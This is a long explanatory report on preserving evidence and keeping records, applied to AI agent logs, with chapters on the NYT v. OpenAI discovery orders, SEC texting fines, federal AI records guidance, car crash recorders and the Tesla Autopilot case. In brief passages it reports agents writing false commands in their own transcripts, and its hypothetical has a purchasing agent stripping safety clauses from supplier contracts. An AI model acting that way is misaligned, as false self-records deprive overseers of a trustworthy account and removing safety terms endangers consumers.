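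Both government decisions make sense for a case that other documents can settle, but they left Google with no extra penalty in those cases for losing the chats. An agent log may be the only good evidence of what happened, so an adverse inference would matter much more to the customer in the cumin case than it did to the US government.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other news publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, which could show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted. In later filings, OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without an order.

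On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it. Three days later she refused to reconsider, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

The order ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

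OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the preservation order covered consumers and businesses that used OpenAI's programming interface on ordinary terms. A deployer's agent records could therefore have been kept beyond the usual 30 days because of a dispute that did not involve the deployer. OpenAI could use the saved data only to meet legal obligations, and the deployer's own legal opponents had no automatic access to it. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported that organisations were rushing to adopt zero-data-retention agreements in response, though it gave no figures. If so, the order encouraged companies to avoid having their records stored.

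The parties then fought over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first wanted a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. When Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that disclosing so many conversations was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. Stein upheld her order in January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had decided that users were adequately protected because the sample had been cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, identifying details would be removed, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the material.

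In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified for it about the data, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She postponed the decision on sanctions.

In a July sanctions motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations and replaced them with others before handing over the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools that searched tens of millions of conversations. They ask Wang to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work. On intent, they rely on *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025),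 in which the Second Circuit held that a party has to prove intent to deprive only by the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. In August, OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to rewrite history and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

Part of this dispute concerns billions of logs that OpenAI compressed. The publishers say the compression made them unsearchable. Compressed data still exists, so a judge might not regard it as lost. Deployers often archive old agent logs in a similar way to save money, and a victim who can't afford to unpack them may be little better off than if the deployer had deleted them.

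### Agent logs on a 30-day timer

If the meal maker deletes its agent logs after 30 days, the log of the cumin order is gone when the customer falls ill on day 35. A federal judge would not impose penalties under Rule 37(e), because the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit on day 30. Routine deletion before a lawsuit is foreseeable is generally lawful unless another law requires the company to keep the data.

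The result would probably change if a different customer had reacted to the same batch on day 25 and threatened to sue. The meal maker would then have had five days to stop the timer. If nobody remembered the timer, the judge might find a failure to take reasonable steps but no intent. If the purchasing manager received a reminder on day 29 and let the deletion go ahead, the Google and Skanska rulings would support a finding of intent.

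Even on day 35, the duty still covers the logs from day 5 onwards, which may show the agent removing safety clauses from other contracts. The timer deletes another night's log every day, so a company that takes ten days to find the right setting loses ten nights of logs. A lawyer who writes to the meal maker straight away should therefore name the agent's logs, its instructions and its software version, since the person who receives the letter may not know that the software stores them.

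A short deletion timer can save a deployer money. In the model, suppose that staff read the logs within the month, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6%, and that a complaint arrives before deletion in one accident out of ten. The victim's chance of proving the case is then 0.6 in those accidents and 0.2 in the rest, or 0.24 on average. The deployer expects to pay 0.6% × 0.24 × $10 million, or $14,400 a year, plus $5,000 for the records. The total of $19,400 is less than the $41,000 it would pay if it kept the logs for years, and slightly less than the $20,000 it would pay with no logs.

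A deployer does better with a deletion timer than with no logs as long as complaints arrive before the timer deletes the logs in fewer than one accident in eight. A truck driver who breathes in fumes will complain the next day, while someone harmed by a mislabelled ingredient may not fall ill for weeks. Society is also better off with the timer than with no logs, because fewer people get hurt. But most people hurt in accidents where the harm appears slowly will find that the evidence has gone, and the deployer will have broken no rule.

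### Logs that only the provider holds

Like discovery, the duty to preserve extends to data that a company controls on someone else's computers. Some federal courts hold that control requires a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept a practical ability to get it. The meal maker would have control under either test if it could download its agent's transcripts from the software vendor's website. Once it expected a lawsuit, it would have to download them or tell the vendor to suspend automatic deletion.

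If the contract gives the meal maker no access to the vendor's records, the customer is in a much worse position. The vendor is not yet a party to any lawsuit and usually has no duty to the customer to preserve anything. The customer's lawyer can send the vendor a letter, but in most cases can't issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, until the customer sues. Thirty days may pass before the lawyer learns which company runs the software.

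The publishers' motion describes the opposite problem. They report that OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of its large business customers' conversation logs. OpenAI says its policies let those customers' administrators decide how long to keep their content. The deployer and the provider could therefore each refer an outsider to the other. Giving the deployer a contractual right to the transcripts would prevent this, but a deployer that prefers not to have them has no reason to negotiate for that right.

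With zero data retention, the provider has nothing to preserve after processing, apart from the exceptions. If the meal maker chose that setting long before anyone was hurt, it has lost no evidence. Switching to it the week after the hospital called would look much worse. Rule 37(e) applies to information that a party has lost, so it doesn't fit a transcript that nobody stored. A judge could still follow the TorrentSpy reasoning and order the company to switch storage back on, and jurors might draw conclusions from the date of the change.

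### When another law requires the record

*Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001) suggests a way around the problem of timing. Byrnie, a man, applied for a job as an art teacher at a Connecticut school and sued for sex discrimination after the school hired a woman. The school had thrown away papers from the selection process. Normally the court would have considered only whether the school expected a lawsuit when it threw them away. But a federal employment regulation required the school to keep such records for two years, whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

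Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011) quotes the Second Circuit's holding that breaking this rule could count as the breach of duty that an adverse inference requires. The person asking for the inference had to belong to the group the regulation was meant to protect, and a rejected applicant did. The school had destroyed the papers deliberately, which was enough to show fault, and the court revived Byrnie's discrimination claim.

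Breaching the regulation established only a duty to keep the evidence. In *Ciacciarella v. Bronko* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut used the test from Byrnie, which also required the party seeking the inference to show that the evidence was relevant and that whoever lost it had a culpable state of mind. The Byrnie ruling still worried employers. Hogan Lovells' *Spoliation by Oversight*, a law firm's warning to them, lists employment laws that require companies to keep records for one to six years, and a workplace safety rule that requires them to keep records of exposure to toxic substances for 30 years.

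Rule 37(e) limits Byrnie in federal court. For electronic records, a judge can no longer allow an adverse inference just because a company deliberately deleted a file that a regulation required it to keep. The judge must also find that the company did so to keep the file out of the lawsuit. *Amended Rule 37(e)* also notes that an independent obligation to keep a record does not by itself create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. Byrnie still matters for paper, for physical evidence and in state courts that follow its reasoning.

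A company's own retention policy can also hurt it in litigation. *Amended Rule 37(e)* mentions *CTB v. Hog Slat*, in which a company's failure to impose a litigation hold required by its internal rules was enough to trigger the duty to preserve. A deployer with an ambitious written policy for its agent logs could therefore face a risk that a deployer with no policy avoids.

Still, a legal duty to keep records would change the cumin case. Suppose a regulation required food companies to keep, for two years, the instructions, inputs and actions of any agent that edits a safety clause. On day 35, the log would still exist, and the hospital's call would trigger the duty to preserve it. A manager who then deleted it could not blame a routine timer, and Rule 37(e) would allow an adverse inference if the judge found intent.

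If the meal maker had broken the regulation by deleting the log on day 30, a federal judge would probably still find that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit and refuse the inference. The customer would then depend on the regulator to punish the breach, unless the regulation also required courts to presume the worst about a missing log, as some proposals for AI agents would. If the judge allowed the evidence, the customer's lawyer could still tell the jury that deleting the log was illegal. A company with no duty to keep the log could reply that it deletes everything after 30 days.

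## Corporate retention rules: duties to create and keep records

That reply is usually legally sound unless a specific rule covers the record. Federal food safety rules, for example, generally require manufacturers to keep safety records, such as their checks on suppliers, for two years, but they don't require the meal maker to store what its purchasing agent read or wrote.

### Deleting under a policy

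In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the accounting firm's conviction for persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. As a federal investigation approached, Andersen's managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and staff destroyed large quantities of Enron papers. The Court reversed because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind.

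The justices wrote that it is "of course, not wrongful" for a manager to tell employees to follow a valid retention policy in ordinary circumstances (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2005). According to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory*, this holds even for policies that a company adopts partly to keep information from others, including the government. The decision was narrow because it rested on one faulty jury instruction under one statute. But it gives the meal maker a good defence of a 30-day timer that the company set long before anyone was hurt.

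Congress created a broader offence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, too late to apply to Andersen. Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to impede a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation can be "actual or contemplated", according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Obstruction of Justice*. A purchasing manager who deleted the cumin log on day 20, fearing a visit from the federal food regulator, could therefore commit a crime before anyone fell ill.

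Section 1519 helps the customer's private lawsuit much less, because it protects bankruptcy cases and matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The prosecutor also has to prove intent, which is hard when the records were deleted automatically. A manager who never turned logging on has not destroyed, concealed or falsified anything.

### What a stockbroker has to record

Securities law closes this last gap for broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for their customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, lists the records these firms must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep them. A firm that never recorded a customer's order has broken the rules even if it deleted nothing.

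For each order, the firm must record the terms, the account, and the times it received and executed the instruction, among other details. This applies even to orders it never executes. The firm must also keep the business messages it sends and receives, including internal memos. The retention periods below come from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online edition of Rule 17a-4.

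| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily trade records, ledgers, record of securities held | 6 years |
| Order records and business communications | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports on unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months |
| Incorporation papers and minute books | Life of the firm |

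To guard against tampering, the firm can store records in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, which was the only option for electronic records until the SEC amended the rule. It can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the name of the person responsible, so that an examiner could recreate the original. Either system must check its own accuracy automatically and have a backup, and the firm must be ready to hand over any record immediately.

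These safeguards protect a record only after it enters the archive, so unerasable storage would have preserved the false commands that some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts. To keep a reliable agent record, a firm would have to capture commands from the system that carries them out as well as from the agent's transcript.

The burden of keeping required records is moderate. The SEC estimates that Rule 17a-4 takes an average broker-dealer 254 hours a year, plus about $5,000 for storage, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms*. A firm that also stored every AI agent's transcripts would pay more.

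### Fines for unrecorded messages

Brokers often discuss business by text or WhatsApp on their own phones, which leaves their firms without a copy. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted widespread failures to keep such messages and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 SEC actions in the campaign that followed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, ran its own campaign. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) reported that the CFTC imposed $710 million in penalties on 11 institutions in a single round.

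The SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year, or about $24 million per action. The CFTC's penalties bring the total to nearly $3.6 billion, according to Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*. Firms also had to hire independent consultants to review how they kept messages.

| SEC round | Firms fined | Combined fines | Average fine |
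|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion | $69 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | over $390 million | $15 million |
| September 2024 | 11 | $88.2 million | $8 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | over $63 million | $5 million |

The January 2025 fines ranged from $600,000 to $12 million. The SEC started with some of the largest banks, so the falling average fine doesn't prove that firms had improved.

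A firm broke the rules by not having the message, so the SEC didn't need to know what the message contained or show that anyone had lost money. A fine for a missing record therefore doesn't depend on what a victim can prove, and it can outweigh the $21,000 a year that the deployer in the economic model saves by keeping no records. If the fine were $600,000, the smallest in the last round, a 3.5% yearly chance of paying it would cancel the saving. If keeping records also took 254 hours a year, at $100 an hour, the chance would have to be about 7.7%. Unlike a general fine for accidents, this one falls only on companies without records, so raising it always makes keeping records more attractive.

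The regulator still has to discover that records are missing. Missing text messages are fairly easy to detect because the other person usually has a copy. An agent's reasoning may have no second copy, but an examiner could compare the agent's orders with the firm's stored transcripts and ask about any order without a transcript.

A federal case in Illinois shows that a recordkeeping charge can be easier to bring than a fraud charge. The SEC accused brokers at Arete Wealth Management of steering customers into an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and of hiding this by texting. Choe and Patrone report that in February 2026 the judge dismissed the theory that two brokers had committed fraud by using unrecorded messages. He let the SEC proceed with its charges that the firm had failed to keep the messages and that the same two brokers had aided that failure. The brokers knew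 that the firm banned texting, and the judge inferred that they also knew it would not store their texts.

Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* attributes firms' greater recordkeeping efforts to the fines. This is likely, given the size of the fines, though nobody has measured how many business messages still go unrecorded. A broker who wants to avoid creating a record can also phone the customer, since the rules don't generally require firms to record calls.

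### The SEC changes its mind

The SEC's present leaders regard the campaign as a mistake. In April 2026, the agency said the cases had "identified no direct investor harm", misread the law and used its resources poorly. By March 2026, it had brought no similar actions for more than a year. Enforcement has not stopped completely, however. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US broker-dealers, fined one firm $750,000 in January 2026.

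The critics' claim about harm is weaker than it looks, because nobody can tell whether a lost message would have revealed fraud. In an August 2024 announcement, reposted in Mondo Visione's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), the SEC said that missing records deprive it of evidence for its investigations. But the critics are right that most of the missing messages were probably trivial, and a $24 million fine for failing to keep trivial messages can push firms to record far more than is useful.

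Firms also complain that they can't comply even when they try. *Communications Retention Rules*, a proposal from the trade association SIFMA, would add a safe harbor, so that a firm with reasonable policies would no longer be automatically liable for each missing message. This would be fairer to a firm whose staff ignore a genuine ban on texting. But the SEC would then have to argue about whether the policy was reasonable, and a firm that wrote a good policy but seldom enforced it might escape liability.

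The SEC's September 2024 round of penalties is a better model. Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty because it had reported itself and worked to comply, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024). The SEC still charged the firm, so the duty remained strict, but waiving the penalty rewarded it for policing itself, much as Arlen and Kraakman recommend. Two commissioners still dissented because Qatalyst had been trying to solve the problem for at least sixteen years.

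The rules had not changed when the Illinois judge ruled that, for now, they "say what they say". The SEC has also refused to undo earlier settlements. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase that limits the duty to messages about a firm's "business as such".

### Lending and employment files

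Most companies have narrower duties to keep the file on a particular decision. Under Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in lending, a lender must keep a consumer's application and the recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. For most business loans, the period is 12 months. Federal employment rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year after making the record or the decision, whichever is later. Public schools and local governments must keep them for two years, which is the rule that helped Byrnie.

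These retention periods are short but useful. A rejected job applicant normally has 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, so the records should still exist when the charge arrives. A 30-day deletion timer would destroy them well before the filing deadline.

The employment rule covers records that an employer has "made or kept", so the employer is fairly free to make fewer. Suppose a recruiter's AI agent ranks 300 applicants and the company saves only the ranking. The company must keep the ranking and the applications for a year, but it probably broke no rule by not saving the agent's written explanation of why it placed one applicant last.

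Lending law goes somewhat further. A lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, at least on request, so it must be able to reconstruct part of the decision, but it does not have to keep everything an agent considered. Both rules also matter mostly when somebody disputes a decision, whereas the SEC could fine a broker-dealer even if no customer had complained.

### Is an agent's transcript a record?

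Suppose a brokerage firm's AI agent reads a customer's email asking for a safer portfolio, compares several bond funds, sells some shares and replies to the customer. The email and the reply are clearly business communications, and the sale needs an order record. The agent's comparison of the funds is harder to classify because it is neither a message nor an order.

| Part of the agent record | Likely position under the broker-dealer rules |
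|---|---|
| Emails to and from the customer | The firm must keep them for three years |
| The order to sell | The firm must make a record and keep it for three years |
| An employee's prompt to the agent | Unsettled; it may resemble an internal memo |
| Reasoning text and searches | Unsettled; probably not communications by themselves |
| Software version and permissions | No specific rule, though supervision may require them |

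FINRA has not settled the open questions about AI records. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that FINRA's rules, including those on recordkeeping, apply to generative AI as to any other technology. The report suggests that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. It also warns that agents' long chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do. Nearly all of this is advice, but FINRA also requires firms to have a reasonable system of supervision. A firm that can't explain its agent's trades may struggle to meet that duty even if the agent's transcripts are not records.

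Choe and Patrone report that Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, acknowledged in February 2026 that AI-generated records had worsened the confusion over which communications firms must keep. The agency has withdrawn a 2023 proposal on firms' use of predictive software, which might have expanded their recordkeeping duties.

In *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), Therese Craparo said that an AI output is probably a record if it is the evidence that a firm carried out a compliance check, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. The lawyers agreed that a firm must capture what a chatbot tells customers. Anthony Diana thought most firms were accepting the risk of not capturing everything from the AI tools that staff use internally, because their legal departments didn't want to stand in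 the way of AI.

Some firms keep internal AI chats for longer in their ordinary office software, without moving them to an unerasable archive. They could then produce the chats if a regulator later decided they were records. This is encouraging because it shows that uncertainty can lead companies to keep more, though these firms probably do so because they remember the texting fines. A company that has never faced such a fine could just as easily respond to uncertainty by making sure no transcripts are created.

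### Federal employees' prompts

The same question arose in government in 2026. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to make and preserve adequate records of their decisions. In August, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advised that using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. The material's status depends on factors such as whether an agency relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into its own systems.

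Under this guidance, a prompt is likely to be a record if an agency saves it and employees circulate it or use it for official purposes. The agency has not necessarily "received" text that is stored on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers. The guidance also covers AI products that let users switch the log of their queries on or off. A log that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder is probably a private file, like rough notes.

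The comparison with rough notes makes sense for much everyday AI use. Officials have never had to record every thought or search. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million government AI users in May. Keeping everything they typed would make the important records harder to find and create a large store of sensitive data.

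Each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and several of the tests depend on whether it chose to save the material. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their use of AI effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Suppose an official asks a chatbot which of two grant applicants to reject, follows the answer and writes a short memo giving other reasons. The prompt influenced the decision, so the official should probably preserve it. But if chat logging was off, an inspector would see only the memo.

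Other public bodies define public records more broadly. King County, in Washington state, tells its staff that both prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business. *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), published in September by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, argues that the public is as entitled to see prompts as it is to know which people helped to make a policy. Two senior House Democrats are also pressing for records of President Trump's AI use, according to *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026).

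The National Archives describes five common uses of AI, in which a person asks for research, a summary, a draft, a meeting transcript or a revision. In each, an official reads the result and can later explain what happened. If an AI agent approved grants by itself, there would be no official who could explain the decision, so the comparison with private notes would fail. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. Until then, an agency that lets an AI agent act has a general duty to document its decisions, but the Act provides no fine like the SEC's for failing to make a record.

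## Vehicle event data recorders: a mandate that standardised evidence

Nearly every car that American carmakers sell has an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash and usually sits in the module that fires the airbags. US regulators never required carmakers to install recorders, but they set out what a recorder must store if a carmaker chose to fit one. The European Union later made recorders compulsory.

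### How a recorder works

While the car is moving, the recorder writes measurements such as speed and braking to a rolling buffer, a temporary memory in which each new measurement replaces the oldest. The recorder saves these measurements only if a crash triggers it.

Under the US rules, known as Part 563, a recorder must respond when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. It then copies data from the last few seconds into permanent memory and adds data from the crash itself. If an airbag fired, the recorder locks the file so that no later event can overwrite it. Otherwise, the file stays unlocked and a later crash may replace it.

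Part 563 lists 15 data fields that every recorder must store. They include the change in the car's speed during the crash, its speed beforehand, the accelerator position, whether the brakes were on, whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. One field shows whether the recorder finished writing the file, so an investigator can tell a complete record from one cut short when the battery failed. The rules do not require recorders to store names, locations, sound or pictures.

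The carmaker must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is for sale, so an injured person's lawyer can hire an expert to read the data without asking the carmaker for help.

### A standard without a mandate

In *Event Data Recorders* (2006), the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set uniform requirements for collecting, storing and retrieving crash data. These rules, known as Part 563, have applied since September 2012, but only to new cars that have a recorder. In December 2012, NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory in light vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because carmakers were already fitting recorders to more than 99% of new vehicles.

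In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to work out how long a recorder needs to run. The original rules required five seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second. A car at 62 miles an hour covers about 45 feet between samples at the old rate and nine feet at the new one. NHTSA's research found that 20 seconds would capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a driver rolling through a stop sign, which five-second recordings usually missed.

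Carmakers were supposed to meet the new standard from September 1, 2027. After they objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the start by a year and phased in the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 1, 2028, half from 2029, three-quarters from 2030 and all from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

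The delay resulted from a weakness in the rules. They cover only cars with recorders, so a carmaker can avoid a stricter standard by removing the recorder or switching it off. The industry's main trade association warned that some manufacturers might do this if they couldn't redesign their recorders in time, and NHTSA accepted that the risk was real. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little more than new software and some extra memory.

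NHTSA estimates that the upgrade will cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle, which alone seems too little to make a carmaker give up a useful device. But suppliers explained that a longer recording may need a larger reserve of power, which could mean a new circuit board and housing, and perhaps new crash tests. A carmaker halfway through a model's life might therefore prefer to disable the recorder for a few years. Making recorders compulsory would have removed that option, though NHTSA might still have had to allow more time to comply.

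### Why carmakers installed recorders

NHTSA estimated that about 64% of 2005 models had some form of recorder before Part 563 existed. This seems to contradict the economic model above, in which a company avoids records that would help people sue it. The share of cars with recorders kept rising even though carmakers face many lawsuits and Part 563 made their files easier for opponents to read.

One explanation is that an airbag controller already has to measure how quickly the car is slowing down, so storing the measurements costs little. General Motors began fitting recorders to some cars with airbags in the 1970s, and engineers used the data to learn how airbags behaved in real crashes.

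The files also tend to help carmakers in court. Suppose a carmaker faces 100 claims a year, each worth $1 million, that an airbag failed to deploy when it should have. If juries have only the wreck and the driver's memory, they might side with 30 claimants. If recorder files show that the airbag was at fault in only 20 cases, the carmaker saves $10 million a year. In the model's terms, a victim is less likely to prove the case when records exist.

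Most of what a recorder stores describes the driver's conduct, such as speeding, not braking or not wearing a seat belt. The carmaker chooses to install the device, but the driver usually bears the consequences of what it records. A company that uses an AI agent, by contrast, would be recording its own conduct.

The history of recorders is therefore evidence against only the broadest version of the claim that liability deters recording, which is that companies avoid every record that might reach a court. Companies may still avoid records that would mostly incriminate them. The standard fields are not a proper test of this, because they show whether the driver braked but not what the car's automated systems detected or decided.

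### Compulsory recorders in Europe

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU's general vehicle safety law, requires an event data recorder in every new car. The requirement took effect in July 2022 for newly approved models and in July 2024 for all new cars, with later dates for trucks and buses. Owners and carmakers can't switch the recorder off. It must store much the same data as an American recorder, along with the state of the car's safety systems.

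EU lawmakers tried to prevent the recorder from being used to track people. It must keep its data inside the vehicle. It may store the car's type, variant and version, but not the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the individual car or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, including checks on whether a type of vehicle should stay on the market.

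These limits protect drivers well but make the file less useful to a victim. The file does not identify its car, so an expert has to document extracting it from a particular wreck. The regulation also gives an injured person no right to see the data. National law determines whether a court can order someone to hand the data over, and countries differ on how freely police and courts may use it.

The EU recorder shows what happened to the car, but it may not show whether a person or an automated system was driving. Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop paying attention until the car asks for help. Each car with such a system needs a second recorder, which adds a short entry whenever something on a fixed list happens. The entry gives the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason. Unlike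 the first recorder, it keeps no rolling buffer of speeds.

The list includes switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The software version running at the time must also be identifiable. The regulation assumes that 2,500 entries cover about six months of use, after which new entries replace the oldest. If a car crashes while its driver is watching a film, the entries should show whether the system had requested a takeover and how many seconds the driver had to respond.

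German law also requires the keeper of an automated car to have the data on who was in control passed to others who need it to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. The data generally has to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

The United States has no equivalent. A group within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asked NHTSA to adopt the IEEE standard for this second kind of recorder, arguing that it would provide a "Scientific Witness" that can distinguish human from machine operation. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the proposal it was deciding. The agency is taking part in UN talks on global rules for automated driving, which may include such a recorder.

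### Who may read the data

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a US recorder the property of the vehicle's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else may retrieve it only with a court order or the owner's consent, or for a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care or traffic safety research, provided that researchers do not disclose who owned the car.

Ownership therefore stops an insurer or a carmaker from reading the file in secret, but it doesn't let a driver withhold it from a court. A driver who expects a lawsuit also has a duty to preserve evidence, so scrapping the car could amount to spoliation.

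Physical access is harder to control. The IEEE group warned that someone could plug a device into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or erase the file. It proposed locking the data with encrypted keys that the owner and people with a legal exception could use. NHTSA has not adopted this proposal either.

The Act protects what the event data recorder retains. Modern cars collect far more data, including video, and send some of it to the manufacturer. The most revealing evidence about a crash may therefore be on a company's servers, and the Act probably does not make that evidence the driver's property.

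### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which controls speed and steering but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

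After a crash, a Tesla packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Electrek (2025), an electric vehicle news site, reported that this snapshot contained video, data from the car's internal network and the event data recorder's file, and that Tesla's servers received it within about three minutes. The car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective. From May 2023, they asked for the crash data and the annotated video that Tesla can make from a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla handed over some video and logs but said its servers had no snapshot. It had searched for the two identification numbers under which it normally files such data, found neither, and concluded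 that the car had never sent the snapshot.

The car's computers were still with the Florida Highway Patrol. About two months after the crash, a police investigator had taken them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. This mattered because powering on the computer can start software updates that overwrite deleted files.

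In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers and hired a hacker known online for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's memory, he found the data marked for deletion and a message confirming that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

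The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. She refused in April 2025, because she found too little evidence that Tesla had acted on purpose and because the plaintiffs now had everything they needed three months before the trial. She did find a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" and ordered Tesla to pay the lawyers' and experts' costs of recovering and testing the data.

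Thadani and Siddiqui report contrary testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team, who said somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. But someone can delete a file without knowing it matters to a lawsuit, and Bloom was not persuaded that anyone had deliberately tried to destroy evidence.

According to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla on August 1, 2025, including $200 million in punitive damages. It found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash.

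Both sides used the recovered video. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the data, because it proved that an attentive driver had time to react. A driver who looked up only when the car detected the vehicle could hardly have stopped, so Tesla's argument depends on McGee being able to see the end of the road earlier. That is plausible because there were signs and reflectors.

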